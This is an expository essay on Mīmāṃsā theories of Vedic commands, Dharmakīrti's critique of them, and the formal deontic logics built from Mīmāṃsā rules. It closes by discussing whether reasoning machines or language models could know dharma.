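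In the next verse, Dharmakīrti takes the command "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra" and asks what proof there is that it does not mean one should eat dog's flesh. Brahmins regarded dog's flesh as one of the most polluting foods, so the example was meant to offend, but almost any other action would have served the argument equally well.

He thinks Vedic commands lack a speaker whose wishes could settle their meaning, as a speaker's wishes do in an ordinary request. The Sanskrit word *saindhava* can mean either salt or a horse from the Indus region. If a man at dinner asks his servant for *saindhava*, the servant brings salt because he knows what someone who is eating is likely to want. If he brings a horse, his master will correct him. On the Mīmāṃsā view, a Vedic command has always existed, so there are no speaker's wishes to guide a priest's interpretation, and nobody can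 correct him if he misunderstands it.

### The reply from ordinary usage

The Mīmāṃsakas had an obvious reply in Śabara's view that the Veda uses the same words as everyday speech, with the same meanings. Anyone who speaks Sanskrit knows the words for fire and for offering, and nobody uses them to talk about eating a dog. The priests can therefore understand the command without knowing what an author meant by it.

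Dharmakīrti first answers that ordinary words often have several meanings. A listener can learn from usage what a word can mean, but not which of these meanings it has in a Vedic sentence. Someone would have to know this, and the Mīmāṃsakas themselves hold that nobody can perceive such things.

Dharmakīrti also accuses the Mīmāṃsakas of ignoring ordinary usage when it suits them. In everyday speech, he says, heaven is a place of superhuman happiness where extraordinary beings live, and Urvaśī is a nymph who lives there. But Mīmāṃsakas took "heaven" to mean happiness itself and "Urvaśī" to be the name of a ritual implement. If they can abandon the ordinary meaning of these words, he asks, why should ordinary usage be decisive for "agnihotra"?

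Dharmakīrti's last objection is that ordinary usage is just the way people talk. He says Mīmāṃsakas want the very thing they hate, because they refuse to trust human beings about dharma yet rely on human beings to find out what the Veda commands.

The last objection is weaker than it sounds. A Mīmāṃsaka can trust people about language without trusting them about dharma, because people who are unreliable about heaven may still be reliable about how they use the word "milk", since they can observe one another using it.

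He can also answer the objection about ambiguity, because his school had developed detailed rules for deciding between interpretations. *Philosophy And Vedic Exegesis In Mimamsa* describes a two-part formula that priests recite over a sacrificial cake. One half refers to making a seat for the cake and the other to placing the cake on it. Śabara assigned each half to the action it is most directly connected with, without having to ask what anyone had intended. Rules of this kind would never allow the agnihotra injunction to be read as a command to eat dog's flesh. A Mīmāṃsaka could add that he departs from the ordinary meaning of "Urvaśī" only because that meaning would make the Veda refer to a particular person and so give it a beginning.

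But such rules work because of how people speak. A listener connects a phrase with the nearest suitable one because speakers who want to be understood usually put related phrases together. If nobody arranged the words of the Veda, it is not clear why their closeness should show anything. Usage in general depends on speakers in the same way. When a man says "milk", his listeners assume that he means milk because he wants them to understand him and knows how they use the word. They cannot assume this about the words of the Veda if nobody chose them with listeners in mind.

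The dog's-flesh argument shows that a Mīmāṃsaka's confidence about what the command means depends on assuming that an eternal text follows the habits of human speech. He cannot learn this from the Veda, because he would have to interpret the Veda to find it there. But the argument gives no reason to suspect that the command means something disgusting, and he may fairly invoke Kumārila's rule against raising doubts without evidence.

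Buddhists also had difficulty interpreting scripture. The Buddha had been dead for about a thousand years when Dharmakīrti wrote, so nobody could ask him what he meant, and Buddhist schools disagreed about which of his statements to take literally. But they knew they were looking for what he had meant, even when they could not determine it, and they could treat the ordinary usage of his time as evidence because he had been talking to people he wanted to help.

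Dharmakīrti thought that the Mīmāṃsakas, without such a fact to look for, were presenting their own opinions as the Veda's. He compares two men who give directions. One points to a post and claims, "This post says that this is the road." The other says on his own authority that it is the road. Dharmakīrti invites his readers to work out the difference. A traveller who asks either man is relying on someone who may be wrong, but a traveller who believes that the post has spoken may not think to ask how the man knows.

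## What a Vedic command makes known and what reasoning may add

Dharmakīrti asked how anyone could know what a Vedic command means if no one intended a meaning. Mīmāṃsakas replied that its words have their everyday meanings, but they disagreed about the optative verb ending, which marks such commands in Sanskrit and is translated as "should". Because Kumārila, Prabhākara and Maṇḍana explained this ending differently, they also disagreed about what the Veda makes known and why people could not learn it any other way.

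### Kumārila: bringing about a result

Kumārila thought that a verb such as "sacrifices" expresses an effort to bring something about (bhāvanā). Someone who hears that a man should bring something about will want to know what, by what means and how. For a sacrifice, the object is heaven, the instrument is the sacrifice itself, and the procedure is the series of smaller rites that other Vedic sentences describe (Freschi 2010). The command therefore means that the man should bring about heaven by sacrificing.

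According to Kumārila, the optative ending expresses a second effort, which belongs to the words themselves. By prompting the man to act, the words bring about his effort to reach heaven.

On this view, a command must involve a result because people need a reason to act. *Sahrdayaloka Part 01* quotes Kumārila's remark that even a dull man does nothing without a purpose. The Veda commands the viśvajit sacrifice without mentioning a result or saying who should perform it. Interpreters supply the phrase "one who desires heaven", and for Kumārila's followers this gives the sacrificer something to gain.

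This is why Kumārila located dharma in the connection between a rite and its result, which nobody can perceive.

### Prabhākara: a duty that only a command can express

Prabhākara gave the result a smaller role. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Prabhākara's Subversion of Śabara's Theory of Human Motivational Behaviour* (2021) explains that he took "one who desires heaven" to identify the person commanded, whereas Śabara had taken heaven to be the outcome of the action. Similarly, owning a house makes a person liable for property tax, but she does not pay the tax in order to own a house. For the viśvajit, Prabhākara's followers supplied the same phrase as Kumārila's, but they did so because a command has to be addressed to someone.

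According to a theory that Maṇḍana reports, the listener learns from the command that he has a duty (niyoga), and he is aware of being bound to a task as directly as he is aware of pleasure. The duty is distinct from the sacrifice, which is both what he has to do and the means by which he fulfils the duty. Hugo David discusses this theory in a chapter of *A Road Less Traveled* (2021), edited by Eltschinger and colleagues.

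Prabhākara also held that past, present and future apply to what people do, not to what they ought to do. A sacrifice happens on a certain day, and someone who predicts it can be right even if the sacrificer has no duty to perform it. His commentator Śālikanātha, who wrote around 900, interpreted this cautiously to mean that the duty does concern something in the future, but the verb ending does not present it as future. Others took Prabhākara to mean that the duty itself has no place in time, which the Mīmāṃsaka in Jayanta's dialogue about sages also seems to believe.

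Maṇḍana attacked the bolder version by comparing something that never was, is or will be to a flower growing in the sky, a stock Indian example of a nonexistent thing. Sucaritamiśra mentions a possible answer, that time itself exists although it is not located at any time. Another answer is that to exist is to be knowable through a means of knowledge, so a duty exists if a command makes it known. David hesitates to attribute this idea to Prabhākara himself. This answer will not persuade a Buddhist, who denies that the Veda's commands are a means of knowledge and so has no reason to admit that the duty exists.

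Maṇḍana also objected that commanding is something a person does, so a Veda without an author cannot command anyone. This is a serious difficulty for Prabhākara, whose own example of an ordinary command is a student who says he is doing what his teacher told him to do. Such a student feels bound because of who his teacher is. Prabhākara can say that the duty lies in what the words express and not in anything a speaker does, but he still has to explain why a person should feel bound by words nobody has addressed to him.

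Despite these problems, the theory gives the exclusion thesis its best defence. Kumārila had written that nobody can perceive dharma before or after a rite, because at those times it is not yet, or no longer, a means to the result. Uṃveka abandons this argument in his commentary on it, objecting that nobody would begin a rite that was not already a means to something good. He instead explains the verse in Prabhākara's way, saying that a duty has no contact with past, present or future and so could not be perceived even by a yogi who foresees the future.

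The theory supports the claim that people learn duties from commands, but it does not show that the commands must come from the Veda. If the God of Nyāya ordered people to give alms, his order would also express a duty, and unlike a Vedic command, it would have a commander. Prabhākara therefore still needs arguments against rival sources of commands.

### Maṇḍana: the means to something desired

Maṇḍana thought that a command gives people information. In his view, "bring the cow" indicates that bringing the cow is a means to something desired, although the listener has to work out what is desired. Likewise, the command to sacrifice indicates that sacrificing is a means to heaven. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Fixed duties vs imperfect duties* describes this view as reducing commands to descriptions of states of affairs.

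Kumārila had already said that a command makes known a relation between a goal and the means to it. According to David (2013), in *Action Theory and Scriptural Exegesis in Early Advaita-Vedānta (1)*, Maṇḍana was original in making this relation the meaning of the verb ending and in using it to explain all deliberate action. Maṇḍana held that sensible people act when they know that an action will get them something they want, whether someone told them or they worked it out themselves. He defended this position in the *Vidhiviveka*, which, according to EFEO's *Vidhiviveka of Maṇḍanamiśra* (2023), examines every theory of commands current in his time.

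Later logicians thought that usefulness alone did not explain why people act. In one example David reports, someone might be glad to touch the moon but does not try, because he cannot reach it. In another, nobody eats honey mixed with poison, although the honey would taste good. The logicians therefore required an action to be feasible, useful and free of seriously bad consequences.

Freschi (2020), in *Why do people respond to commands?*, raises two other problems. People feel that a command applies to them before they consider whether the action is worthwhile, and they often fail to do what they know would be best for them. Maṇḍana can answer the first by saying that people acquire a habit of obeying because the commands they hear as children are usually for their own good. The second is harder for him, because a man who knows that sacrifice leads to heaven and wants to go there may still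 not sacrifice, even though he has all the information that is supposed to make him act.

The Veda's fixed duties are the greatest difficulty for the view that rites are simply means to a result. A householder must offer the agnihotra all his life, whether or not he wants anything from it. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Maṇḍana on sacrificial duties* (2023) asks what result a person could be relied on to want every day. It also points out that people may perform fixed rites as well as they are able, whereas a rite for a particular result must follow the rules exactly. If both are means to a result, it is strange that carelessness ruins only the second. Prabhākara can explain this difference more easily, because people are familiar with duties that require only their best effort.

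Maṇḍana also had to explain why nobody can perceive that a sacrifice leads to heaven. As David describes the problem, a sacrifice that can produce heaven presumably has that capacity during the performance. Maṇḍana allowed that the senses might improve indefinitely, as long as their objects are present. A being with good enough senses could then perceive the capacity, even if heaven itself was years away.

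Maṇḍana replied that the capacity arises in the sacrificer's self, not in the rite, as the rite ends. Since the capacity does not exist until the rite is over, no one can perceive the two together.

This does not seem to be enough. A gardener never sees a seed and the plant that grows from it at the same time, but she remembers what she sowed and learns that one produces the other. Similarly, a being who could look into people's selves might notice that a new capacity appeared after every sacrifice. Sucaritamiśra and Pārthasārathi answered more simply that nobody perceives a capacity. People know a seed's capacity from the plant it produces, but the corresponding effect of the agnihotra is heaven, which they cannot observe.

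For Maṇḍana, the Veda informs people about causes that are hidden from them, much as a physician tells a patient what a drug will do. Nothing about such a fact prevents someone else from knowing it, so the exclusion thesis depends on the arguments against yogis, inference and omniscient teachers. If any of these fails, the Veda is no longer the only source. Maṇḍana's account also makes the Veda easier to refute, because a claim about what causes what can be false. If men who perform the rite for cattle never get any, they have evidence against the command as he understands it.

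In a Japanese introduction to Mīmāṃsā theories of sentence meaning, Kataoka contrasts Kumārila's theory with Prabhākara's ethics of duty. He calls Kumārila's theory utilitarian because the result motivates the agent. He traces the disagreement to one in Jaimini's aphorisms, between Jaimini and another teacher, Bādari, over whether a rite serves its result or people perform it for its own sake.

### Which words go with which rite

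Once people accept the Veda's commands, Mīmāṃsā uses reasoning extensively to interpret them. A large sacrifice involves hundreds of formulas, utensils and minor offerings, and the Veda often doesn't make clear where each one belongs. In aphorism 3.3.14, Jaimini lists six kinds of evidence for deciding this, from strongest to weakest, and says that when two conflict, the earlier one prevails.

| Evidence | Example |
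|---|---|
| Direct statement | a sentence whose grammar makes a verse the instrument of a particular act of worship |
| What the words indicate | a formula that begins "I cut the grass" goes with cutting the sacred grass |
| Connection within a sentence | a sentence about a ladle also mentions a kind of wood, so the ladle should be of that wood |
| Context | offerings that the Veda commands in its section on the new- and full-moon sacrifices belong to those sacrifices |
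| Position | the third formula in a list goes with the third offering |
| Name | a task named after the hotṛ priest is his to perform |

The standard example of such a conflict is a verse that addresses the god Indra. A priest who had only the verse would use it to worship Indra, since its words indicate him. But another Vedic sentence is a command to worship the householder's fire with this verse. The Sanskrit case endings mark the verse as the instrument of the worship and the fire as its object. This is a direct statement, so it prevails. The priest addresses the verse to the fire and takes "Indra" figuratively, as a title that suits the fire.

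Jaimini ranks some kinds of evidence as weaker because they are further from the purpose. The verse mentions Indra, but it does not say that anyone should use it to worship him. To conclude this, an interpreter has to suppose a command to use it that way, and he may do so only if the verse would otherwise have no use. The sentence about the fire already gives the verse a use. Evidence lower on the list requires more suppositions. An interpreter who relies on context, for example, has to suppose a connection within a sentence, then a suitable meaning, and finally a command.

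In the same ranking, what words indicate takes precedence over their connection in a sentence. Śabara therefore assigned the two halves of the formula for the sacrificial cake to different actions, although the second half refers back to the first.

This reasoning does not create a new duty, since the priest already knew he had to use the verse somewhere. But it does affect what he ought to do, and Jaimini defends the ranking by an argument about interpretation, not by quoting a Vedic command. Similar principles later influenced Indian legal theory, and *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (2017) turns some of the school's rules about commands into a formal system.

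### The fat man and the finished sacrifice

Mīmāṃsakas also used postulation to fill gaps in what the Veda says. In their standard example, Devadatta is fat but never eats by day, and his friends conclude that he eats at night because they cannot otherwise reconcile these two facts.

Kumārila found a similar conflict in the command to sacrifice. The Veda teaches that a sacrifice leads to heaven, but the sacrifice is over within hours or days, and the sacrificer may live for another forty years. Something that no longer exists cannot produce a result. Kumārila concluded that the sacrifice leaves behind something that lasts until the sacrificer reaches heaven, which he called apūrva, "what was not there before". He defined it as an ability that the rite or the person lacked before the performance, and according to David, he thought it resides in the sacrificer's self.

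The same reasoning applies within a single sacrifice. The new- and full-moon sacrifices are parts of one whole, but priests perform them about two weeks apart. If the first part left nothing behind, it could not contribute to a result that depends on both. Kumārila denied that this makes apūrva, rather than the sacrifice, the real cause of heaven. When people say that they cook with firewood, they take it for granted that the wood burns, and they still count the wood as a cause of the cooking.

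The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard not to regard apūrva as an ad hoc invention to explain how Vedic rites can work. It adds that the charge is less clear for someone who already feels the force of the command, and who therefore has reason to think the duty makes sense. Kumārila also uses an invisible link to explain the delayed benefits of study and farming, so he does not assume one only for sacrifices.

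A more serious objection is that Devadatta's friends can rule out his eating secretly by day because they have watched him, whereas nobody has watched the sacrificer reach heaven. A critic can therefore avoid the conflict by denying that he gets there. Even someone who accepts the Veda's promise need not accept apūrva, because God might remember the sacrifice and reward it later. The argument shows only that, if the promise is true, something must connect the rite with its result.

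Prābhākaras also used the word apūrva, but to mean the duty itself. They too held that it outlasts the rite, so it could connect the rite to its later result.

### Texts that nobody can find

Brahmins performed many rites and followed many rules that they could not find in the Veda. They made offerings to their ancestors on certain days in winter, obeyed their teachers, and dug ponds and set up water stalls for travellers. Their authority for these practices was smṛti or the custom of respectable people. In aphorism 1.3.1 Jaimini states the objection that, if dharma rests on the Veda, people should disregard whatever is not in it.

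He answers in the next aphorism that the same people perform both kinds of action. The Brahmins who composed and followed the law books also studied the Veda and performed its sacrifices, so one can infer that they had Vedic authority for the other practices too. Śabara considers the objection that a long tradition may still be worthless, like a tradition about colours among people who were all born blind. He thinks the Brahmins' case is different because they had access to a source, the Veda, and could have forgotten the text while remembering its instructions.

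Kumārila developed this into an argument by elimination. The lawgivers might have been mistaken, discovered these duties themselves, relied on other human beings, or lied. He thought it simpler to suppose that they knew a Vedic command. Its text may have disappeared, or it may survive in a branch of the Veda that other families recite. Some Prābhākaras went further and held that certain Vedic texts were never recited by anyone and have always been known only by inference.

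Jaimini treated a text inferred from custom as a real Vedic command. People in the east of India celebrated a spring festival called Holākā, from which someone might infer a command that applied only to easterners. Jaimini argued that Vedic commands are normally general, so the command behind the festival must apply to everyone.

He also set two limits. According to aphorism 1.3.3, people should not infer a text that would contradict one they have. At a soma sacrifice the priests set up a post of fig wood, and a traditional rule requires them to wrap the whole post in cloth. But a Vedic sentence requires the singer to touch the post while he sings, which he cannot do if cloth covers all of it. Śabara therefore rejected the rule. Anyone who hears the Vedic sentence already knows what to do, so he has no need to suppose a second text that says the opposite.

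Aphorism 1.3.4 adds that people should not infer a hidden Vedic text if they can see a motive for the practice. Śabara suggests that some priests wrapped the whole post because they wanted the cloth. One rule tells a man to remain a celibate student for forty-eight years, and Śabara says that some men may have begun this practice to conceal their impotence. The hidden text was supposed to explain why people do something that brings no visible benefit, so it is unnecessary if greed or embarrassment explains the practice.

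Kumārila disliked rejecting rules from respected law books. He pointed out that priests could wrap the post and leave a gap for the singer's hand. He preferred to use these two aphorisms against outsiders, especially Buddhists, whose teachings contradict the Veda and, he thought, have obvious worldly motives. When he had to admit that Buddhists also teach good things, such as non-violence, he compared these teachings to milk in a dogskin bag.

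### Inference with the Veda as a premise

Kumārila insisted that people cannot infer dharma, and the inference to lost texts seems to contradict this. A Brahmin sees his neighbours perform the winter offerings, infers a Vedic command, and concludes that he ought to perform them too. He has learned a duty by inference from what he observed, without hearing any Vedic sentence about it.

Kumārila can reply that the Brahmin infers that a text exists. People can perceive both texts and practices, and in many cases the same community follows a practice and recites a command for it. The inference is therefore supported by observed examples, which an inference from the agnihotra to heaven lacks. The Brahmin then learns his duty from the command, as a man might learn of an inheritance from a will that he has not read but has good reason to believe exists.

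This reply works, but it changes the claim. Hearing the Veda is no longer the only way to know dharma, because someone can know a duty by reasoning that the Veda must contain it. The claim is now that every such chain of reasoning must end in a Vedic command. Apūrva and the six kinds of evidence are consistent with this, since in both cases people reason from commands they already have.

The argument for lost texts also depends on Kumārila's view that nobody perceives dharma. Without that view, he could not dismiss a Naiyāyika who infers from the winter offerings that a sage once perceived their benefit. If someone doubts his arguments against yogis, the lost text is only one explanation among several. It may not be the simplest, since people often keep up customs because their grandparents did, without any text or sage.

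Jaimini's second limit allowed people to discount a practice if the priests had something to gain from it. This creates a different problem, because priests also had a good deal to gain from the Veda's own sacrifices. The usual fee for a basic soma sacrifice was 112 cows.

### A living, a structure of power or a shared tradition

The Cārvākas concluded that Brahmins invented the rites to make a living. A verse in the medieval survey that Cowell translated lists the agnihotra and the three Vedas among the ways men without sense or vigour support themselves.

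A Mīmāṃsaka will say that greed can explain a practice only if somebody introduced it, and that nobody introduced the Veda's commands. The Cārvāka denies the second claim. He is comparing two explanations, as Śabara did with the cloth, and he thinks it is simpler to suppose that a few clever priests invented the commands than that the text has no author. To answer him, a Mīmāṃsaka needs independent evidence that the Veda has no author, and the evidence from memory and unbroken recitation is not strong.

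The charge still does not explain everything. Priests who live by sacrifices may sincerely believe in them, as physicians usually believe in their treatments. A householder who pours milk into his own fire twice a day pays very little to anyone. Even if greed did produce a command, the command could still be true, although there would be one less reason to believe it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a subtler criticism by Sheldon Pollock, a modern historian of Sanskrit culture. It concerns how Mīmāṃsā supported Brahmin authority, and it does not depend on anyone having been dishonest. Kumārila's argument let defenders of the law books claim that these works rest on the Veda. The law books assign duties by class, so rules made by particular men at a particular time could acquire the standing of an eternal text. Pollock argues that scholars in other fields then had to present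 their own disciplines as resting on the Veda and suppress evidence of their history. The encyclopedia connects this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's observation that every established order tends to make its arbitrary features look natural.

Pollock's account describes the effects of a doctrine, and a doctrine can be true even if its effects are bad. But the account weakens one argument for the Veda. Mīmāṃsakas argued that the Veda has no author because nobody remembers one. If Brahmin scholars valued texts for having no history, they had a reason not to preserve the memory of an author, so the lack of such a memory is weaker evidence. This does not show that they forgot or hid an author, since people may have lost track of the Veda's composers long before Mīmāṃsā existed.

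The philosopher J. N. Mohanty is more sympathetic. In a 2007 essay that the encyclopedia quotes, he takes authorlessness to mean that the author's intention does not matter for understanding the text. He sees the Vedas as the founding texts of the Hindu world. They provide a horizon within which Hindus have understood themselves, and let each generation reinterpret dharma.

This fits the way Mīmāṃsakas worked. A priest who uses the six kinds of evidence to place the Indra verse asks about grammar, context and position, never about what an author wanted. Mohanty also explains why someone inside the tradition might be loyal to the Veda without first proving it true. But Kumārila would probably not have described himself this way, because he thought that the rules of interpretation lead to correct answers and that the agnihotra really does take people to heaven. And if Mohanty is right that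 the Veda provides a horizon for moral thinking, there can be other such horizons, so a Buddhist or a Jaina can say that his own scriptures provide one too.

The encyclopedia accepts much of Mohanty's reading but adds that someone has to do the interpreting, and that Kumārila's arguments helped reserve that role for Mīmāṃsakas. The role gave them great power when a custom was said to rest on a lost Vedic text. A woman who wanted to know whether a family custom was binding could not look up the lost command, and the traditional rules barred her from studying the Veda herself, so she had to ask a scholar whether the command had ever existed.

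## Whether a machine that only reasons could discover dharma

Mīmāṃsā scholars applied rules of interpretation to decide whether a custom was binding. Some of these rules are precise enough to write as axioms, so that a computer program can work out what follows from a set of commands. *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic*, by the logicians Agata Ciabattoni, Francesco Genco and Björn Lellmann and the Sanskritist Elisa Freschi, writes such rules as axioms of a deontic logic, or logic of obligation. This logic gives an idea of how much Mīmāṃsā reasoning a machine could take over, and helps identify exactly what a machine without the Veda would lack.

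### Three axioms

The logic adds two operators to ordinary logic. O(φ/ψ) means that φ is obligatory under the condition ψ. In the agnihotra command, φ is the offering and ψ is the desire for heaven. The team put the condition inside the operator because Mīmāṃsakas held that a command identifies the person it applies to by his desire. □φ means that φ is necessarily true. The team took □ from S4, an existing logic, because Mīmāṃsakas did not distinguish necessity from certainty.

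Each axiom generalizes a rule that Mīmāṃsakas used in interpreting texts.

| Axiom | Meaning | Interpretive rule |
|---|---|---|
| □(φ → ψ) ∧ O(φ/θ) → O(ψ/θ) | If one action necessarily involves another, a duty to do the first is also a duty to do the second. | a rule in the *Tantrarahasya*, a late Mīmāṃsā work |
| □(ψ → ¬φ) → ¬(O(φ/θ) ∧ O(ψ/θ)) | Incompatible actions are not both obligatory under the same condition. | the "half-hen" rule, which Kumārila used: nobody can cook half a hen and keep the other half for laying eggs |
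| □(ψ ↔ θ) ∧ O(φ/ψ) → O(φ/θ) | A duty that holds under one condition holds under any equivalent condition. | Śabara's discussion of who is eligible to sacrifice |

The axioms are broader than the rules. The half-hen rule, for example, concerns using one thing for two purposes, while its axiom covers any two states of affairs. The extra breadth is useful because, if φ and ψ are both the same impossible action, the axiom implies that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

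To find out what follows from a set of commands, the team turned the axioms into a sequent calculus. Each line of a proof has assumptions on the left and possible conclusions on the right, and it means that if all the assumptions are true, at least one of the conclusions is. Such systems often include a rule called "cut", which lets a proof use an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the final line. A program working backwards from the final line would have to guess these results. The team proved that this logic never needs the cut rule, so proofs can be built entirely from formulas that occur somewhere in the final line. The program then has only finitely many lines to try, and it records the ones it has tried to avoid going round in circles. It always reaches an answer, though the time can grow exponentially with the length of the premises.

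### A rite for killing an enemy

The team tested the logic on a problem that Mīmāṃsakas discussed for about two thousand years. The śyena ("hawk") is a one-day soma rite that is supposed to kill the sacrificer's enemy. The Veda tells anyone who wants to kill his enemy to perform it, but it also forbids harming any living being. The team used four premises, in which ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds:

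1. O(¬harm/⊤): whatever the circumstances, one should not harm a living being.
2. O(śyena/desire): someone who desires to harm his enemy should perform the śyena.
3. □(śyena → harm to the enemy): performing the śyena harms the enemy.
4. □(harm to the enemy → harm): harming the enemy is harming a living being.

Standard deontic logic cannot place a condition inside its obligation operator. A man who wants to harm his enemy therefore ought to perform the śyena, which means he ought to do harm. He also ought not to do harm, and in this system the two obligations contradict each other.

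In the Mīmāṃsā logic, premises 2, 3 and 4 also imply O(harm/desire), a duty to do harm that applies only if one desires to. The half-hen axiom would rule this out if the premises also contained O(¬harm/desire), but they contain only O(¬harm/⊤). To replace ⊤ with desire, a program would have to prove that everyone necessarily desires to harm an enemy. It cannot, so it never reaches a contradiction.

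The team also described eight possible states of a person, defined by his desires and actions. In one of them he has no wish to harm an enemy, performs no śyena and harms nobody, so he violates neither command. The team connects this with Prabhākara's puzzling remark that a prescription is about what has to be done but does not say that it has to be done. The scholar Theodor Stcherbatsky had dismissed the underlying idea that the Veda makes the śyena obligatory without urging anyone to perform it. On the team's reading, the idea makes sense because the duty falls only on people who want to kill, and nobody is required to want that.

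The solution has drawbacks. In this logic, a ban that holds "whatever the circumstances" does not imply a ban for a man who hates his neighbour, because that implication would bring back the contradiction. The logic shows that the two commands are consistent, but a man who already wants to kill his enemy will still violate one of them whatever he does.

### Corrections and links with artificial agents

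The first premise misrepresents Mīmāṃsā, as van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues explained in *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics* (2022). It treats "do not harm" as an obligation to refrain from harm, whereas Mīmāṃsakas regarded it as a prohibition. Fulfilling an obligation brings a reward, but respecting a prohibition only avoids a penalty. Someone under an obligation not to lie must resolve not to lie, and is rewarded for that resolve. The revised logics therefore have a separate operator for prohibitions. They also use a stronger logic of necessity, S5, and a new axiom that combines two fixed duties into one if a person can perform both.

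Van Berkel and colleagues built a separate logic for each of three Mīmāṃsakas. Prabhākara's solution is much the same as before. Kumārila's is an improvement because it treats the śyena as an elective rite, which people may omit without penalty, so even a man who wants to kill his enemy can obey the Veda by doing nothing. Maṇḍana held that the śyena is a means to the enemy's death but also to bad karma, and that no rational person would accept the bad karma to bring about the death.

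So far the links between these logics and artificial agents are slight. The original paper suggests that extensions of the logic might guide a self-driving vehicle that cannot avoid harming someone. It compares this with the medieval philosopher Veṅkaṭanātha's view that the śyena is the best method for someone determined to kill an enemy anyway. WWTF, a Viennese science fund that supported the research, classed the project as 5% artificial intelligence and mentioned computer ethics as a possible use. In 2023 Dik gave a talk called *Exploring preferenced permissions: From Sanskrit Philosophy to AI* as part of a project on training AI agents with ethical rules.

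Mīmāṃsakas understood a permission as an exception to a ban, but thought a person would still do better not to use the exception. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) added an operator for such permissions in *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions* and tested it on legal and philosophical puzzles, not on a working machine.

This research is about what follows from commands, not whether a machine could discover dharma without them. The classical philosophers did not discuss machines, so the answers below are inferences from their positions.

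### A machine with nothing but observations

Suppose a machine has a record of every agnihotra anyone has offered, including how each householder performed it and everything that happened to him until he died. It might find that men who made the offering lived longer, and recommend the rite for health. But it would have no evidence about heaven, because the records stop at death. A more powerful machine would find more patterns in the same records, but they would still include no case of a sacrificer reaching heaven. Kumārila's regress argument would also apply to any indirect sign the machine tried, since the machine would need observed cases to connect that sign with heaven.

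Kumārila would expect better instruments to reveal only more objects of the kinds we already observe. Jayanta would disagree, but greater reasoning power would not settle their dispute.

The machine could learn a great deal about what people believe. It might predict which acts make a Brahmin uneasy more accurately than he could, but on Kumārila's account of guilt, it would only be learning about his upbringing.

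The axioms of the original Mīmāṃsā logic specify what follows from an obligation and which obligations exclude each other, but none of them establishes that anything is obligatory. They would all be true in a world where nobody had any duties. So if the machine's premises are consistent and do not mention obligations, it cannot use this logic to prove that anything is obligatory.

This does not refute philosophers who think reason supplies basic moral principles, since they can say the logic lacks an axiom. The team took its axioms from Mīmāṃsā texts, so the logic unsurprisingly contains no independent source of duties.

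Maṇḍana's logic instead defines duties in terms of facts. Roughly, an action is obligatory if it is sure to reduce a person's bad karma and he can either do it or not do it. A machine given the facts about which actions reduce bad karma could therefore derive duties without any command among its premises. It would still need a way to learn those facts, since nobody observes bad karma.

### A machine that has the commands

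Suppose instead that someone gives the machine the Veda's commands. From the premises that a Brahmin ought to perform rituals and that these require grain, it can conclude that he ought to have grain. It can also extend prohibitions. Van Berkel and colleagues give the example of a ban on crossing the ocean, which also rules out taking a job on the other side.

A machine could even help with complicated cases from the law books. A Brahmin may not ordinarily take up a merchant's work, but he may do so in distress. Even then he may not trade in sesame, except to exchange it for grain if he has none. Ciabattoni and colleagues show that their logic can represent these rules together without contradiction. A program that used it could derive that a destitute Brahmin may exchange his sesame for grain, though he would do better not to if he had any choice.

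None of these conclusions is a new Vedic command. Maṇḍana's logic, for example, implies that a man who wants to kill his enemy is forbidden to perform the śyena, but the Veda contains no such prohibition. Van Berkel and colleagues treat such results as derived duties because Mīmāṃsakas believed that nobody can add to the Veda's commands or change them. Like a priest who works out which formula goes with which offering, the machine would learn something about dharma by reasoning, but only because it started from the Veda.

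The machine would also have to use its conclusions carefully. In the logics for Prabhākara and Kumārila, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, a result known as Ross's paradox. A machine that considered only the derived duty might burn the letter. The result is harmless if the machine also considers the original duty, since burning the letter does not fulfil it.

By design, these two logics also lack a rule for separating a duty from its condition. Given that a man wants to kill his enemy, the machine does not conclude that he has an unconditional duty to perform the śyena. It can report what the Veda prescribes for someone with that desire, but not what he ought to do all things considered.

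Someone also has to put the commands into symbols. The original team wrote the ban on harm as an obligation, and correct deduction would not have exposed the mistake. A machine might learn to do this too, since Mīmāṃsā's rules are supposed to give the same result whoever applies them. But Mīmāṃsakas did not list the rules in one place. The original team considered about 200 of them, about 50 of which concerned duties, and had to identify many of these from the way authors used them in argument.

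The machine would probably have no dharma of its own. Mīmāṃsakas held that a command applies only to an eligible person, who must be the right kind of living being, be able to perform the action and, for many rites, want the result. A machine that is not alive and does not want heaven could work out a householder's duties without having any itself. Prabhākara thought that a listener learns of a duty by becoming aware that he is bound by it, so on his view the machine's knowledge of dharma would be rather second-hand.

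### A language model that has read the Veda

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to produce more text. If its training text included the Veda, it can repeat and explain the sentence "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra". Each school would require something more before calling this knowledge.

For a model to know dharma, a Mīmāṃsaka would require it to have a definite cognition, for example that the agnihotra leads to heaven. Mīmāṃsakas thought that cognitions belong to selves, and their texts do not settle whether a program could have one. If it cannot, the model contains the command without knowing it, as a manuscript does. If it can, the model does not first have to prove that the Veda is reliable. But its training text presumably also includes Jaina warnings about sacrifice and Dharmakīrti's remarks about dog's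 flesh. Kumārila did not count a doubtful cognition as valid, so the model would have to resolve any doubt these raised by argument, as a human reader would.

The model must also recognize which sentences are commands. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether several models classified sentences as expressing obligations. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, classified 2% of a set of everyday scenarios this way when they lacked words such as "must" or "should", and 98% when the researchers added such words. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 0% to 54%. These words also raised people's ratings, but by much less. Worked examples combined with explicit reasoning reduced the bias, and newer models may not share it.

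Mīmāṃsakas would have regarded this as a serious mistake, because they identified commands by meaning and context rather than by grammatical form alone. Ciabattoni and colleagues discuss the sentence "One should eat the five five-nailed animals," which looks like a command to eat certain animals. Mīmāṃsakas took it as a ban on eating any others, reasoning that people are already inclined to eat meat and would learn nothing new from a command to do so. A model that reacted mainly to the word "should" would misread the sentence as a command to eat the five animals.

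If someone asks the model about dharma and it repeats a Vedic sentence exactly, a Mīmāṃsaka could treat it like a reciter. But an answer in the model's own words is a new composition, so it lacks the freedom from an author's faults that Mīmāṃsā claims for the Veda. Kumārila compared a tradition with an unreliable beginning to a chain of truthful blind people passing on information about colours. He thought the comparison did not apply to the Veda because the Veda has no beginning, but the model's answer has one.

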